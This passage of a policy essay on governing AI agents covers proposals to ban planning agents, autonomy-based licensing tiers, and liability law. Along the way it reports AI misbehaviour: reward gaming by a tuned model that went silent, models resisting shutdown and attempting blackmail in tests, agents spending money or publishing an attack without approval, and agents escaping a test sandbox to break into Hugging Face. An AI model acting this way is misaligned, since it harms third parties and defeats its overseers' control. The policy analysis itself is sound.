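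*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains why this tie may not hold. A careful predictor of people gives some probability to actions that no person would take, especially simple ones, because its predictions are uncertain in new situations. The tuned model can switch to such an action, incur the penalty once, and continue with little further penalty. For an idealized predictor, the paper proves that a switch to nearly reward-maximizing behavior can require very little drift, and that more human training data barely helps.

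An experiment showed part of this in practice. The open model Mixtral played a student, and a version tuned by reinforcement learning played a teacher, which was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. With a total KL budget of 20 for each conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave its empty replies a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 10, the teacher also moved toward silence, but less successfully. A budget of 10 corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. GPT-3.5 rated the untuned teacher better than the budget-20 one in 89% of comparisons. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the researchers accept that systems of the time were too weak to show the failure they predict. The result still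 weakens the second defense, since a model can stay close to an imitator by this measure and behave quite unlike a person.

Finally, the developer runs the model in a loop. If the scaffold only passes results back and prompts for the next step, the tuned model probably still meets the definition and a pure predictor still doesn't. But if the scaffold collects a hundred plans, estimates how much each would advance a goal over the next year, and carries out the best, the combined system meets the definition even if the model inside it is a pure predictor. Osogami describes such controllers, which range from choosing the best of many samples to searching through branching sequences of steps. They use inference compute, so a capability limit set in training compute wouldn't count the capability they add. Osogami would instead regulate how autonomously agents operate.

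### Catching the wrong systems

The definition could cover nearly every leading model, since reinforcement learning is now standard, while missing a dangerous planner that someone assembles from a permitted model. Mistakes would also have more serious consequences than under the thresholds in force. If a harmless model exceeds the EU's threshold, its developer has to complete some evaluations and reports, but under a ban the developer would lose the whole product. Cohen accepts that there will "absolutely" be false positives and is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary. The argument for acting anyway is that research can narrow the boundary over time and that waiting for a precise one is too dangerous. How persuasive this is depends largely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

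Planning might also arise in systems that nobody trained to plan. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a general system may acquire skills outside its training by combining knowledge with reasoning. They also worry that imitation itself can produce goals that nobody chose. Cohen, by contrast, would exempt pure imitators at any level of capability.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator could turn against people. One is that a model able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which could then pursue its own ends. They reply that a planner inside the model might work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but nothing in the model sends the emails. Another is that a hidden agent might imitate people during training, to protect itself from change, and act on its own goals afterward. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such an agent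 would only approve the work of the part that does the imitating. Something much simpler could do that job, so further training should replace the agent. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and that some model structures complicate it.

Even if the proposal is right about imitators, its exemption for them is fragile. Cohen acknowledges in the interview that retraining an imitator toward another objective might give it abilities beyond those of the people it copies. The retraining can take little compute, as it probably did when OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1. If a company lawfully published a very large predictor, someone with far less hardware could try to turn it into a planner, and controls on large clusters might not stop them.

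### A ban in one country

The ban would favor imitators, agents with short horizons, and agents that ask for help when unsure. Cohen has worked on all three. One design keeps an agent in a sealed room with a single user and ends its task before the door opens, so its effects outside the room cannot change its reward. Another replaces the ordinary predictive base with a cautious one that stops and asks a person when plausible hypotheses disagree. In theory this fixes the weakness found in the Mixtral experiment, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build it.

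These designs are less useful than an unrestricted agent. In the March 2026 talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) said that the known solutions appear to reduce capability unavoidably, and that international coordination will probably be needed to prevent a race to the bottom. If one country adopted the ban alone, its developers would have to sell weaker products than their foreign rivals. In 2024, Cohen proposed restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or signing treaties with them and verifying compliance. Cohen suggested export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests as interim steps.

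Bengio now argues for international rules as well. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports his call for treaties and for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in October he joined some 400 scientists who want such a regulator. But Bengio also hopes to extend Scientist AI into a safe agent. A permanent ban would forbid that agent even if he succeeded, so it would matter a great deal what evidence regulators accepted for lifting the ban.

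A treaty on planning agents would also be harder to verify than a limit on compute. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how long they ran. But to confirm that a rival's training run produced a predictor and not a planner, they would have to see what the run rewarded, and companies and governments guard that information closely.

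## Aguirre's proposal for liability and licences that rise with autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, proposes licensing tiers that would be easier for inspectors to enforce than a ban on planning agents. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The tiers would prohibit only systems that use more than a set amount of computation, which inspectors can count. Below that limit, developers would face heavier liability and stricter licensing the more their systems combined autonomy, generality and intelligence.

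### Three properties and their combination

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define when a system is strong in each property and give examples.

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or someone can easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
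| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general system, across a broad range) | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned several games without being told their rules, AlphaFold is a DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, and o3 is a reasoning model from OpenAI.

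People keep some control over a system that lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence. A self-driving car acts alone but only drives. A passive system may far exceed its user's knowledge, but it needs repeated instructions, which lets the user correct it. In a July 2025 interview on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Aguirre called autonomy the most worrying of the three properties because it removes that check. An assistant that waits for a person runs at the person's speed, while an autonomous one could run 50 times faster, or in 50 copies, and nobody could follow what it was doing. The combination of all three properties also lets a system replace a worker entirely, which Aguirre expects to concentrate wealth and power even if the systems obey their owners perfectly.

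The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that a more capable system might be easier to control because it would better understand what people want. Aguirre agreed that it would understand better but doubted that it would care. He pointed to tests in which models tried to avoid being shut down, including one that attempted blackmail. The tests show that capable models can behave this way, but they don't measure how often models would do so in ordinary use. Much of the case for the plan depends on how one interprets these results.

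Aguirre wants developers to build Tool AI instead. This includes expert systems that only answer questions, narrow systems that outperform people, and general assistants of roughly human ability. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he would allow a tool any autonomy only if there are guaranteed limits on what it can do. A guarantee here means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aguirre thinks tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI, though he concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback.

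### Strict liability and five ways out of it

American law already imposes strict liability for explosives and wild animals. Aguirre would extend it to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, by having legislatures declare that creating or operating one is an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could recover their whole loss from any one of the responsible companies, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Companies that create, provide or host a model would be responsible, but end users would not. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop developing a system that carried a high risk of public harm.

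In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre explains why negligence liability would not be enough. It is hard to trace a fault through a system that its own makers don't fully understand and that several companies helped to build. Lawsuits also take years and tend to end in payments that are small for a large company. Strict liability could be faster to enact than regulation like the EU AI Act, which took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force, because a legislature could settle who pays without first writing detailed technical standards.

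A developer would return to ordinary negligence by qualifying for any one of five safe harbors.

| Safe harbor | Condition |
|---|---|
| Small | Training and running compute stay below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Weak | The system is roughly below human expert level at the tasks it is intended for |
| Narrow | It has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which its developer specifically designed and trained it |
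| Passive | Even after modest modification, it has very little ability to act or do complex multistep tasks without direct human control |
| Guaranteed | It is provably safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm |

The compute safe harbor only requires the developer to supply credible estimates. The other safe harbors require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. A government agency, or an auditor credentialed by the agency, must approve it.

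The compute safe harbor is therefore the easiest to claim, and it fits badly with the rest of the plan because it does not depend on what a system does. DeepSeek-R1's training compute, for example, was around a thirtieth of the highest threshold that Aguirre's formula allows. Unless lawmakers set the threshold much lower, a company could build a general agent on a model trained with that much compute and still be liable only for negligence. Aguirre closes one gap in current laws by counting the teacher's training compute toward a distilled model's total. A small model distilled from one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could not claim the compute safe harbor.

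### The licensing tiers and the caps

Aguirre thinks governments could introduce liability quickly. Licensing would follow, and obeying the licensing rules could then become a separate safe harbor. The appendixes set out five risk tiers.

| Tier | Trigger | Required for training | Required for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case approved by national authorities |
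| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | An approved safety case that the risk of major harm is below authorized levels, plus independent audits that include attacks by testers with and without access to the system's internals |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The national authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on major harm, and specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use |
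| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The appendixes describe RT-4 as "any model that also exceeds" a cap, which could limit RT-4 to models already in RT-3. The policy chapter is clearer and applies the caps to every AI model, whatever its properties. So a passive predictor such as Scientist AI would lose its advantage over an agent once either passed 10^27 FLOP.

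When Aguirre wrote, no model had reached the training cap of 10^27 FLOP. He estimated that leading models had used 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, so starting from the top of his range, it would reach the cap in about a year and a half, or roughly autumn 2026. If the cap were in force, it would probably now be stopping the largest planned runs.

The cap on running speed, 10^20 FLOP per second, has no counterpart in the EU and American thresholds. Aguirre estimates that 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second is enough to process text as fast as a person does, so for ordinary writing the cap would allow at least 10,000 times human speed. The cap is much tighter for hard reasoning. By Aguirre's estimate, o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and competent people solve such puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds.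 Matching their speed would take about as much computation per second as the cap allows.

AI chips would help to enforce the caps. Large clusters would report their work to a remote "governor", by default the chip's seller, and would regularly need its permission to continue. Aguirre calls compute a blunt instrument and wants the caps mainly as a backstop against superintelligence. He notes that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, in five years 10^27 FLOP would achieve what takes about 10^29 today, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

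### Three systems in the tiers

AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in RT-1. DeepMind would not have to meet any requirements before training it, but might have to submit a safety case before release, depending on how risky the authorities thought its uses were. DeepMind could choose among the safe harbors, because AlphaFold is narrow and passive and, by Aguirre's figures, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. AlphaFold could move down to RT-0 only if it were made worse than human experts, which would defeat its purpose. The plan thus places few requirements on this kind of design, except in dangerous subjects. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

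A chatbot without tools is harder to classify. GPT-4 belongs in RT-1 because it counts as general but neither autonomous nor expert. A current chatbot that answers at expert level in many fields would be in RT-2 if it isn't autonomous, and its developer would have to register before training it, then pass independent audits and get a safety case approved before releasing it. But Aguirre's test also covers systems that someone can *easily make* autonomous. People could put GPT-4 in a scaffold, but it was presumably too unreliable at long tasks for the result to count as autonomous. The same scaffold can turn a 2026 model into a working agent, so a strict regulator would put the bare chatbot in RT-3. To stay in RT-2, the developer would have to make the chatbot difficult to turn into an agent. If the developer also narrowed the model to a single field, such as tax law, the product could drop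 to RT-1.

A general coding agent is strong in all three properties and falls in RT-3. Its developer would need approval before training and the full set of guarantees before release, and would be strictly liable for harm unless it qualified for the compute or guaranteed safe harbor. Requiring a person's approval for every important action could move the agent to RT-2, but only if users couldn't easily turn the requirement off, as experienced users of Claude Code often do. Limiting it to one fixed job, such as translating old banking software into a newer language, could also move it to RT-2, and both changes together might move it to RT-1. A proof of safety would free the developer from strict liability and make the safety case easier to write, but the agent would stay in RT-3 because the tiers depend only on the three properties and compute.

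### Who decides what counts as strong

Aguirre gives no numerical scale for autonomy, generality or intelligence. Groups of companies, working with nonprofits and government agencies, would define the terms. Agencies or auditors would apply them to safety cases, and courts would interpret them when a developer had not claimed a safe harbor in advance. Companies would therefore have a large part in writing the definitions that determine their own obligations.

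The appendixes also judge a model's intelligence by the tasks it does best when setting licensing requirements, but by the tasks it is intended for when assigning liability. Suppose a company has a model that proves theorems better than most mathematicians and sells it to book dental appointments. The model is strong for licensing, but if it books appointments less well than a good receptionist, the company could argue that it is weak for liability.

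A bigger problem is that two of the three tests are becoming less useful for telling the leading systems apart. Aguirre already rated o3 as strong in intelligence in early 2025, and leading language models are general almost by definition. For nearly all of them, the choice between RT-2 and RT-3 therefore depends on autonomy, which is the property a customer can most easily add.

### When a customer turns the tool into an agent

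Aguirre admits that avoiding the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence is hard, because pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others. He suggests training models with deliberately limited planning ability, or "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. Such an oracle would be much less useful to a programmer who wants to know how to fix a bug.

The legal part of his answer is firmer. A system must still qualify for the passive safe harbor after "modest modification", and the developer can't shift responsibility to the end user who modifies it. If a bank put a licensed chatbot in a scaffold and let it trade, the chatbot's maker could lose the safe harbor even though it had sold the chatbot to answer questions. The maker would then have reason to watch for such uses and cut off access, which it couldn't do with an open-weight model. Aguirre would give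 open-weight models no exemption from safety requirements and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. A highly capable general model with open weights would therefore find it very hard to qualify as passive.

But because the proposal exempts end users, its strict liability would give the bank no new reason to be careful, even though the bank chose to let the chatbot trade and knows its own business best. The bank could lose this exemption if a court saw it as the operator of a new system rather than an end user.

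### Harms too large to pay for

Joint and several liability helps when a developer can't pay for the damage it causes but its partners can. If an agent causes $20 billion of damage and its developer has $1 billion, victims can collect the other $19 billion from the cloud company that hosts the model. A cloud company facing that risk would want to see the safety case before hosting anything, and this might control small developers more effectively than a regulator could.

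However, no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, and insurers would struggle to price a policy against an event that has never happened and could hit all their customers at once. Aguirre doesn't require developers to carry insurance. He relies on executives' fear of personal liability, on court orders that stop a project before it does harm, and ultimately on regulation, since he considers liability the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risk. Strict liability would therefore matter most for serious harms that a company could still pay for. Preventing the catastrophes that motivate the essay would depend mostly on the caps and the advance approval in RT-3.

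Commercial incentives also work against the plan. Aguirre told *Clearer Thinking* that markets mostly reward systems that are general, smart and autonomous at once, although computing costs favor smaller, more specialized models to some extent. Liability would change this only if the sums were large compared with a company's revenue. He hopes the risk to their own leaders will deter companies from building systems with all three traits until they can make them trustworthy.

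### From an essay to a campaign

Later versions of the proposal keep its aim but drop much of its regulatory mechanism. In a May 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre discusses a newer essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. He argues there for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed by liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the model.

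The institute also published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which grew out of a January meeting in New Orleans. It calls for controllable tools and a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development unless people could clearly control them. Developers would be liable for defects, misrepresentation and inadequate safety controls, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. The declaration doesn't mention strict liability, safe harbors or the three-property test. Omitting them probably made it easier to assemble a broad coalition. The declaration's website lists the Congress of Christian Leaders as well as unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported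 in March that the institute was spending $8 million on related advertising in five American states. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say the institute's efforts will slow innovation and help China.

The proposal in Congress closest to Aguirre's comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and the two announced their bill eight days later. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Sanders and Casar share Aguirre's concern with modification, and the ban would also cover any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill would also pause advanced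 AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations.

That main definition covers generality and intelligence but leaves out autonomy. The bill would therefore ban a passive system that answered at human level or better in every field, while Aguirre's plan could license it in RT-2. Under the bill, the developer would gain nothing by keeping the system passive, which is one of the main redesigns that Aguirre's safe harbors reward.

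## Liability law for harm done by AI agents

Aguirre proposes making developers strictly liable for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Current liability rules seldom mention autonomy, but they still affect designs differently. A court dividing up a loss asks who made the decision that caused it, and when an agent made that decision, there are fewer people to blame besides the companies behind the agent.

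### Who pays today

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline refused the discount and later argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and made the airline pay.

That chatbot only gave advice. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also describes a loss caused by an agent. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged Operator in to a grocery account but had never approved a purchase, and OpenAI had designed it to ask before spending money.

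An American who lost a larger sum this way would usually have to prove negligence, including that the loss was foreseeable. American courts have seldom applied the stricter rules for defective products, because they tend to treat standalone software as a service. Haykel argues that this treatment made sense for passive tools but may not for software that acts.

Victims can also lose money through their own mistakes. States disagree about what a partly careless victim can recover, as the table shows for a loss of $10,000. (South Dakota has a rule of its own.)

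| Rule | Where it applies | Award if the victim is 10% at fault | Award if the victim is 50% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars recovery | 4 states and Washington, DC | $0 | $0 |
| Award shrinks with fault, without limit | 12 states | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Award shrinks, with a bar at 50% | 10 states | $9,000 | $0 |
| Award shrinks, with a bar at 51% | 23 states | $9,000 | $5,000 |

These rules help the maker of an adviser more than the maker of an agent. A user who follows bad advice has chosen to act on it, so the developer can ask the jury to put much of the fault on the user. With an agent, the user's fault is limited to the instructions and access they gave it. Haykel expects developers to argue that users share at least half the blame even then. But that argument doesn't work against a stranger, such as a shopkeeper whom the agent cheats. An agent can regularly deal with strangers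 directly, while an adviser mostly affects them through its user.

Developers can still be sued over AI systems that only give advice. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT's conversations with users, including a 16-year-old who died by suicide. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims.

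### Two European directives, one of them withdrawn

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, which many of today's agents are most likely to cause, so it would not have helped Fowler or Sebastian Heyneman, whose case Yao (2026) recounts in *Acting with AI*. Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000, and Heyneman eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

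The directive's rules of proof put companies with opaque systems at a disadvantage. If a company fails to produce evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive gives as one example a victim who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut these presumptions, and this is easier if it has clear records or a proof of what the system will do. Clear records can also prove the victim's case, so they mainly help companies whose systems are safe.

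Agents and advisers fall under the same rules, but an adviser's maker has an extra argument against liability. The directive does not treat information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper defective. A chatbot's developer could argue that bad advice does not make a chatbot defective either. It is unclear whether judges would accept the comparison for a program that composes its own advice for each user.

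The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability and let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. Two of its provisions would have favored particular designs. First, the presumption would not have applied to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove causation, which would have created a safe harbor for checkable systems. Second, the proposal excluded harm that followed from a person's own decision after an AI system had only given information or advice, on the ground that such harm is no harder to trace than usual. No other European liability text has separated advisers from agents so plainly. Since the withdrawal, fault-based claims, including most claims for money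 that an agent has wasted, depend on national law.

### California and Congress

California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, developers could have claimed less responsibility the more independent they made their agents, an advantage that developers of systems that only give advice rarely had. Defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, which may be easier when nobody can explain how the system works, so the law doesn't make opaque systems more expensive than checkable ones.

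Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products nationwide and let victims sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Its definition covers systems that make recommendations as well as systems that act, so both would lose the protection that software has had as a service. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead give developers immunity for errors their systems made while licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, were using them, provided that the developers published detailed documentation and didn't act recklessly. The professional would be responsible for the result. This would favor products that leave the final decision to a professional, since few doctors would want to be responsible for an agent that acts without them. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January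 2027, unless they become law first.

### How carefully, and how often

Most of these texts use negligence, strict liability, or a mix of the two. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice between them affects how often people do something risky as well as how carefully they do it.

Suppose each task an agent performs causes expected harm of $10, and a safeguard costing $1 per task would cut this to $4. The developer installs the safeguard under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, it spends $1 to avoid owing $10. Under strict liability, it pays $5 instead of $10, with $1 going to the safeguard and $4 to the remaining harm.

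But the rules differ on which tasks are worth doing at all:

- Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing for the remaining $4, so it runs every task worth more than $1.
- Under strict liability, it runs only tasks worth more than $5.

Under negligence, a task worth $3 goes ahead even though it costs $5 once everyone's losses are counted. Judges could in theory call it careless to run such a task, but in negligence cases they seldom ask whether someone did too much of an otherwise careful activity. Suppose an adviser's safeguard also costs $1 but leaves expected harm of only 50 cents. The adviser is then used for tasks worth more than $1 under negligence and more than $1.50 under strict liability. Strict liability therefore discourages many low-value uses of the agent but very few uses of the adviser.

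The result changes if the developer can't pay for the full loss, which is true of any company when the possible loss is large enough. Suppose the $4 reflects a one-in-a-million chance of losing $4 million, and without the safeguard the chance is 2.5 in a million. A developer with $500,000 can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, the safeguard lowers its expected payments from $1.25 to 50 cents, which saves 75 cents but costs $1, so the developer leaves it out. Under negligence, the safeguard removes the whole $1.25, so the developer installs it. With only $100,000, the developer would skip the safeguard under both rules. Shavell made this point in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). It is a problem for supporters of strict liability for agents, because the stricter rule can make a small company less careful.

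### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. If the insurer had to cover the full $4 million, it could charge $6 less per task for an agent with the safeguard, and the developer would spend $1 to get the discount.

But the insurer would need to know that the safeguard works. Haykel describes the lack of loss data as a critical bottleneck, made worse by the variety of settings in which agents operate. Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover the risk. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, meant for policies that cover directors and professionals. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Exclusions this broad apply equally to chatbots and agents, so they give a business no reason to choose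 the safer design.

Other insurers see a market for AI liability cover, and HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced such cover for small businesses in March 2026. Yao suggests that insurers could set premiums partly from an agent's records of its own activity, charging less for agents with good safeguards and more for those that can act outside their assigned task. Safer agents would then be cheaper to run, without any legislature having to define a safe agent.

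### Interface and architecture as a test of care

Courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable care means for an agent. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which courts would examine how developers built the agent and its interface. Yao argues that judges and juries can check whether a feature exists much more easily than they can judge whether an AI system's output was reasonable.

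The agent would have to describe any high-risk action and wait for the user to confirm before taking it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. On long tasks, the agent would also have to check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal, for example by renewing its permissions or stopping after a set number of actions. The company that controls the system's records would have to keep a tamper-evident log of instructions, actions and approvals.

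The remaining duty would also require a system whose advice people may rely on to show its sources and its uncertainty. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Under Yao's standard, the developer might be liable if the interface had presented those decisions as real cases it had looked up. If the interface had labelled them as unverified and the lawyers had ignored the label, the lawyers would bear most of the blame.

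Always-on agents are harder to fit into this approach. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, wakes the agent on a schedule, keeps its memory between sessions and lets it send messages through several services. A user who clicked "allow" during setup has hardly agreed to everything the agent will do over the following months. Yao would therefore require confirmation, periodic checks and logs together. Users could still choose an autonomous mode, and would take on some of the blame if their choice was informed, specific and suited to the risk, but a blanket waiver would not excuse the developer.

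In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it blog freely and had not read the post. Under Yao's approach, the operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly granted and whether they had ignored warning signs. The developer could still be mainly liable for letting the agent publish such claims without review.

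The log also determines which legal rule applies. If it shows a chain of steps from the user's request to the harmful act, the court asks who controlled and approved those steps. If there is no such chain, the agent has drifted to an aim of its own, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. A court could hold a missing log against the company that should have kept it. The standard therefore makes agents more expensive if they are hard to check or never stop to ask for approval.

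The weak point of Yao's framework is its list of high-risk actions. Almost every email affects a third party, so an always-on assistant that followed the list literally would ask for approval all day. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmation requests and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions. The Claude Code figures suggest that many people would turn the requests off. A developer could then meet the standard with confirmation requests that its customers rarely read, although the periodic checks and the log would still help somewhat.

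### Penalties, immunity or a common fund

Haykel's report compares three broad policies, one of which, the "stick", is ordinary liability with easier proof. If a victim showed that an agent had departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the law would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved otherwise. Haykel's economic argument is that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users, because they control the design, the training data and the safety measures.

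The "carrot" gives developers immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure. Examples include the RISE Act and the 2025 version of California's SB 813, which would have given developers certified by approved private bodies a defense against claims for injury or property damage. Those bodies would have depended on developers for income, so they might have competed by being lenient. Haykel doubts that the science of AI reliability is mature enough to justify immunity, since Operator bought the eggs after a leading company had tested it and cleared it for release. A narrower version would protect certified developers only from claims by customers who had chosen to use the product. Strangers could still sue, so the maker of an AI agent would keep more of its liability than the maker of an AI adviser.

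The "net" is a fund that pays victims regardless of fault, like the American vaccine-injury program, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. It would pay Fowler quickly, but it would also weaken the incentive to build safer agents, because victims would be paid from the fund no matter what the developer did. If every developer contributed the same amount, developers of advisers would end up subsidizing developers of agents. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot for financial agents that covers unauthorized transactions above a minimum size. Only the makers of financial agents would need to contribute to such a narrow fund.

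Haykel favors combining these approaches, as the American oil-spill fund does by paying victims first and then recovering the money from the polluter. This suits agents well because a user who has lost money can seldom afford to find out which company in the chain was responsible.

### Delaware's company run by an agent

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC), a legal form for companies managed by an AI agent. Each AIC would have a single owner, either a person or a Delaware business. The draft defines an agent as software that acts without routine human supervision, so software that only advises people could not manage an AIC. A state committee could exempt each company from selected regulations and licensing requirements during a test of up to 24 months.

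An article in Fortune (2026) defends the idea by arguing that a legal entity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach." But the entity may not have much money. According to The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, the owner is shielded from the company's debts as long as the company has adequate capital, logs the agent's activity and tells the businesses it deals with that it is a supervised test. The draft requires a minimum amount of cash but lets Delaware's Secretary of State set the figure. If the minimum were $500,000, a company holding little more would have the same reason as the small developer above to leave out a $1 safeguard that prevents $6 of expected harm.

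The AIC favors agents because it offers exemptions from regulation and lets the owner do without a human manager. Limited liability alone wouldn't favor agents, because anyone can already put an advisory business in an ordinary Delaware limited liability company, which, unlike the AIC, needs no minimum capital.

Other clauses disadvantage the most capable agents. The law would presume that an agent knows any fact it can derive from its structure, abilities and training, and that it intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. A company run by a large general model would therefore be presumed to know far more than one run by a narrow booking program, and would find it harder to plead ignorance.

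Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) offer a different reason for such companies in *How to Count AIs*. They expect agents to split, copy themselves and work in swarms until nobody can tell which one caused a harm. In their "A-corp", every action with legal effect would carry a digital certificate linking it to a company and its human owners. The company would own the money and computing power its agents need, so paying damages would leave them with less for their plans and give them a reason to avoid causing harm. Owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

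The certificate would be useful with any kind of agent, but the incentive works only on one that plans ahead and tries to keep its resources. Cohen and colleagues would forbid such agents because they might also protect their resources from people. The incentive would be even weaker in Delaware, where the test ends within two years and the owner must be able to terminate the agent.

Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. It would exempt many of the companies' filings from public-records requests. In October, James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

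### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. A coalition of state attorneys general soon demanded more information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

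California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of making deceptive promises about safety. The complaint describes models that cheat on tasks, deceive the systems monitoring them and attack third parties. Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

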